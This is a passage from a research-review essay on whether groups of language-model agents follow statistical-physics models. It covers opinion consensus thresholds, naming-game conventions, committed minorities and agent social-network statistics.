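Some newer models don't show the decline. Itkin found none in Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that b stayed stable or rose slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500 for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. A critical group size therefore seems to be a feature of certain models and prompts more than a general law about groups of agents.

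The critical group size also depends on what counts as consensus. Itkin's threshold is b = 1, where a lasting majority first appears, while De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. DeepSeek's b was about 1.9 at every size, so its agents can form a lasting majority in a group of any size but can reach unanimity only in groups of up to about 45. A group of 1,000 would settle with about 27 dissenters. The choice of threshold may partly explain why Itkin's critical size for GPT-4o is about 900 instead of 80.

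The wording of the prompt can change both b and the shape of the curve. De Marzo and colleagues tested five versions of their prompt on three models. With Llama 3 70B, two of the five versions produced responses that tanh doesn't describe well. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one version did, though the mismatch was smaller.

### Agreement without influence

A small preference for one option can have a large effect on a group. Suppose agents respond according to tanh(b·m + h), where h is the preference. With h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses its preferred option 55% of the time. If b is 0.8, the group settles at m = 0.39, so about 70% of its members support that option. Without the preference, the group would stay evenly split. With the preference, the majority for the favoured option grows smoothly as b increases, instead of changing sharply at b = 1.

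*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) tested whether agents belong to the universality class of the two-dimensional Ising model. The agents occupied a square grid, and each saw the "yes" or "no" of its four neighbours and then gave its own preferred state. De Nobili varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and measured how much the average opinion fluctuated. In the Ising class, the peak of these fluctuations grows as L^1.75, where L is the number of agents along one side of the grid.

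Three small models had measured exponents of 1.02 (Llama 3.1), 1.75 (Phi-4-mini) and 2.01 (Mistral). Llama 3.1's exponent differs from the other two by much more than the estimated errors, so the three models can't all belong to one class. The gap between Phi-4-mini and Mistral is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

The exponent for Phi-4-mini agents matches the Ising model's, but De Nobili thinks this is a coincidence. A separate fit showed that these agents hardly responded to their neighbours, and an Ising transition cannot happen unless neighbours influence each other. The grids were also small, with 10 to 24 agents per side. A single matching exponent can therefore be misleading, even when the experiment was designed to measure it.

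The Llama 3.1 agents responded most to their neighbours. But the fitted values imply that, at the lowest temperature, an agent would still give its preferred answer about 94% of the time if all four neighbours gave the other answer. Agreement among copies of a model like this is hardly better evidence than one copy's answer.

These results may not apply to other prompts. "Yes" and "no" are the labels that De Marzo and colleagues avoided because the labels were strongly biased. De Nobili also reports that changing the prompt can greatly alter the balance between bias and influence.

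### Conventions nobody chose

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group. Both choose a name from a list at the same time, and they gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play this game. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group.

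The naming-game experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three 70-billion-parameter Llama models, usually with 24 agents and ten letters as names. Every group settled on a single letter, and all except those running Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by round 15. Each agent gets a turn or two per round on average. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly. A standard mathematical model of the naming game describes this process well.

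The standard model also predicts that every letter wins equally often, but some letters won much more often than others. When the only names were Q and M, no language model had a statistically significant preference in its first choice, yet groups still favoured one name. In Llama 3.1, the asymmetry appeared at the third meeting, so testing single agents without a memory would have missed it. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history returned to Q only 45% of the time.

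Critics argued that training data containing such games could produce the same results. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites two findings in response: the collective bias, and the ability of small minorities to overturn a convention. The bias seems the better evidence, because the standard model of the game doesn't predict it. Minorities that overturn conventions are a familiar topic in work on human groups, which the language models were presumably trained on.

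Ashery and colleagues studied such minorities by adding committed agents that always used the other name. Earlier experiments with people had found that about 25% of a group must be committed to change its convention. For language models, the figure ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Test conditions differed, since the Llama 3 groups were larger and had shorter memories, but the range is too wide to suggest a common threshold.

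To study much larger groups, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, made a table of how likely a language model was to choose each word given every possible memory. They then ran the game from this table, which gave results close to those of the language model itself. Larger groups chose the stronger word more reliably. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose it, and equations for an infinitely large group predicted the outcome. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words.

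This partly shows that the details are irrelevant. In a large enough group, it doesn't matter which agents happen to meet, and the network's weights matter only through the table. But the table can be long, because with two words each meeting has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five meetings has 4^5 = 1,024 possible contents. Researchers also need a new table for each language model and pair of words, and groups running different models can reach opposite results. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents running the four models started with nearly the same preferences.

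These differences persist in large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that as a group grows, the fraction of committed agents needed to change a convention approaches a fixed value, but this value depends on both the old word and the new one. Among agents running a DeepSeek model, 3% were enough to replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

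### Predicting one agent or the whole group

Good predictions of individual agents don't guarantee good predictions of the group. *Physics of Agents* (2026) uses models from statistical physics to predict opinions in networks where agents have positive or negative relationships. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of the simulations published with *Physics of Agents*, each with 32 agents. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 settings, but how much it helped predict the group depended on the kind of test.

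The Curie-Weiss model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true b is 1.05 and we estimate 0.95. Our predicted probabilities for a single agent are off by at most about 2 percentage points. But we predict that the group will split evenly, while the real group settles at m = 0.37, with more than two thirds of its members on one side.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares agents with people in a repeated cooperation game. The agents could reproduce how cooperation changed in human groups, but individual agents followed different rules from people. So even if a simple model correctly predicts a group's behaviour, the group's members may not follow the model's rule. Levels of cooperation also differed markedly between families of language models.

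*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) considers two other simple models. In the DeGroot model, each agent adopts a weighted average of the opinions it sees. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent also gives weight to its initial opinion. Neither has the Curie-Weiss model's threshold at b = 1. Many formulas produce an S-shaped response, so observing one doesn't show which formula is right. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) finds such responses in language models and notes that people in conformity experiments respond similarly.

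These experiments all leave open whether the average opinion is the right quantity to use. In the Curie-Weiss model, who holds an opinion doesn't matter. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity among language-model agents depends on their peers' identity, so identity still matters even when the average opinion is known. The paper cites a similar result for people, who conformed 58% of the time when the majority came from their own group and 8% of the time when it came from another group.

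### What each agent can see

Itkin's *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* comes closer to identifying when details are irrelevant. It replaces each agent with a formula fitted to a language model's choices. If all the agents see the same average, random differences between them largely cancel in a big group, and the error in predicting the group falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

If each community sees its own version of the average, its members share the same error, so it doesn't cancel within the community. With 10,000 agents in ten communities, there are only ten independent errors to average over. Adding members to the existing communities doesn't help, but tracking each community separately does.

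Itkin checked these predictions using 13 sets of responses from models made by five companies. The predictions held for 12 sets, and GPT-4o-mini was a partial exception. This is useful evidence because it identifies a condition under which averages work and tests it on several language models. But Itkin simulated the large groups using the fitted formulas rather than the language models, so the test can't detect behaviour that the formulas leave out.

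### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents, provides data from a less controlled setting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that a few agents produce much of the activity, that measures of popularity follow power laws, and that attention to a post is roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a post gets about a tenth as much attention at ten hours as at one hour. Human platforms show similar patterns.

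The network of AI agents on Moltbook only partly resembles human social networks. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the number of connections grows with the number of users much as it does in human networks. But attention is extremely concentrated, with the top 10% of agents receiving nearly half of all interactions, and agents with many connections tend to interact with agents that have few.

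Power laws can also arise in many ways, and nobody can rerun Moltbook under controlled conditions. It isn't clear how much of the activity comes from agents acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, and cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. If people steer the agents, human-like statistics may reflect human behaviour.

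### A class or a curve?

For now, it seems more accurate to say that many language-model agents fit the same curve than that they belong to a universality class. The number b summarises the effects of the language model, the prompt and the group's size, but these remain relevant because changing any of them can change b. Nor is b an adequate summary when a prompt changes the curve's shape or when agents' responses depend on who holds an opinion.

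Within these limits, the Curie-Weiss model might still be a good minimal model for agents that see everyone's neutral opinions. Measuring a critical exponent would be one way to test this. Researchers could replace a fraction r of the agents' answers with coin tosses, which reduces the slope of their response at m = 0 from b to (1 − r)·b. For DeepSeek's b of 1.9, replacing about 47% of the answers would reduce the slope to 1. Group size would be a poor variable to use for this measurement, because changing it can also change b.

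At that point, the typical size of the imbalance m should shrink with group size N as N^(−1/4), so a group 16 times as large should have about half the imbalance. If the agents chose independently, like coin tosses, it should have about a quarter. Finding the N^(−1/4) scaling in several language models would be much better evidence that they belong to the same class than a shared S-shaped curve.

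Mixed groups would test whether b predicts anything new. Suppose that half of the agents run a language model with b = 0.6 and the other half one with b = 1.8. If they respond only to the average opinion, the group should settle where

m = ½·tanh(0.6·m) + ½·tanh(1.8·m)

A lasting majority should form because the average b is 1.2, which is above 1. But m should settle near 0.51, below the 0.66 expected if every agent had b = 1.2. Researchers could measure each model's b separately and predict this before mixing the two models.
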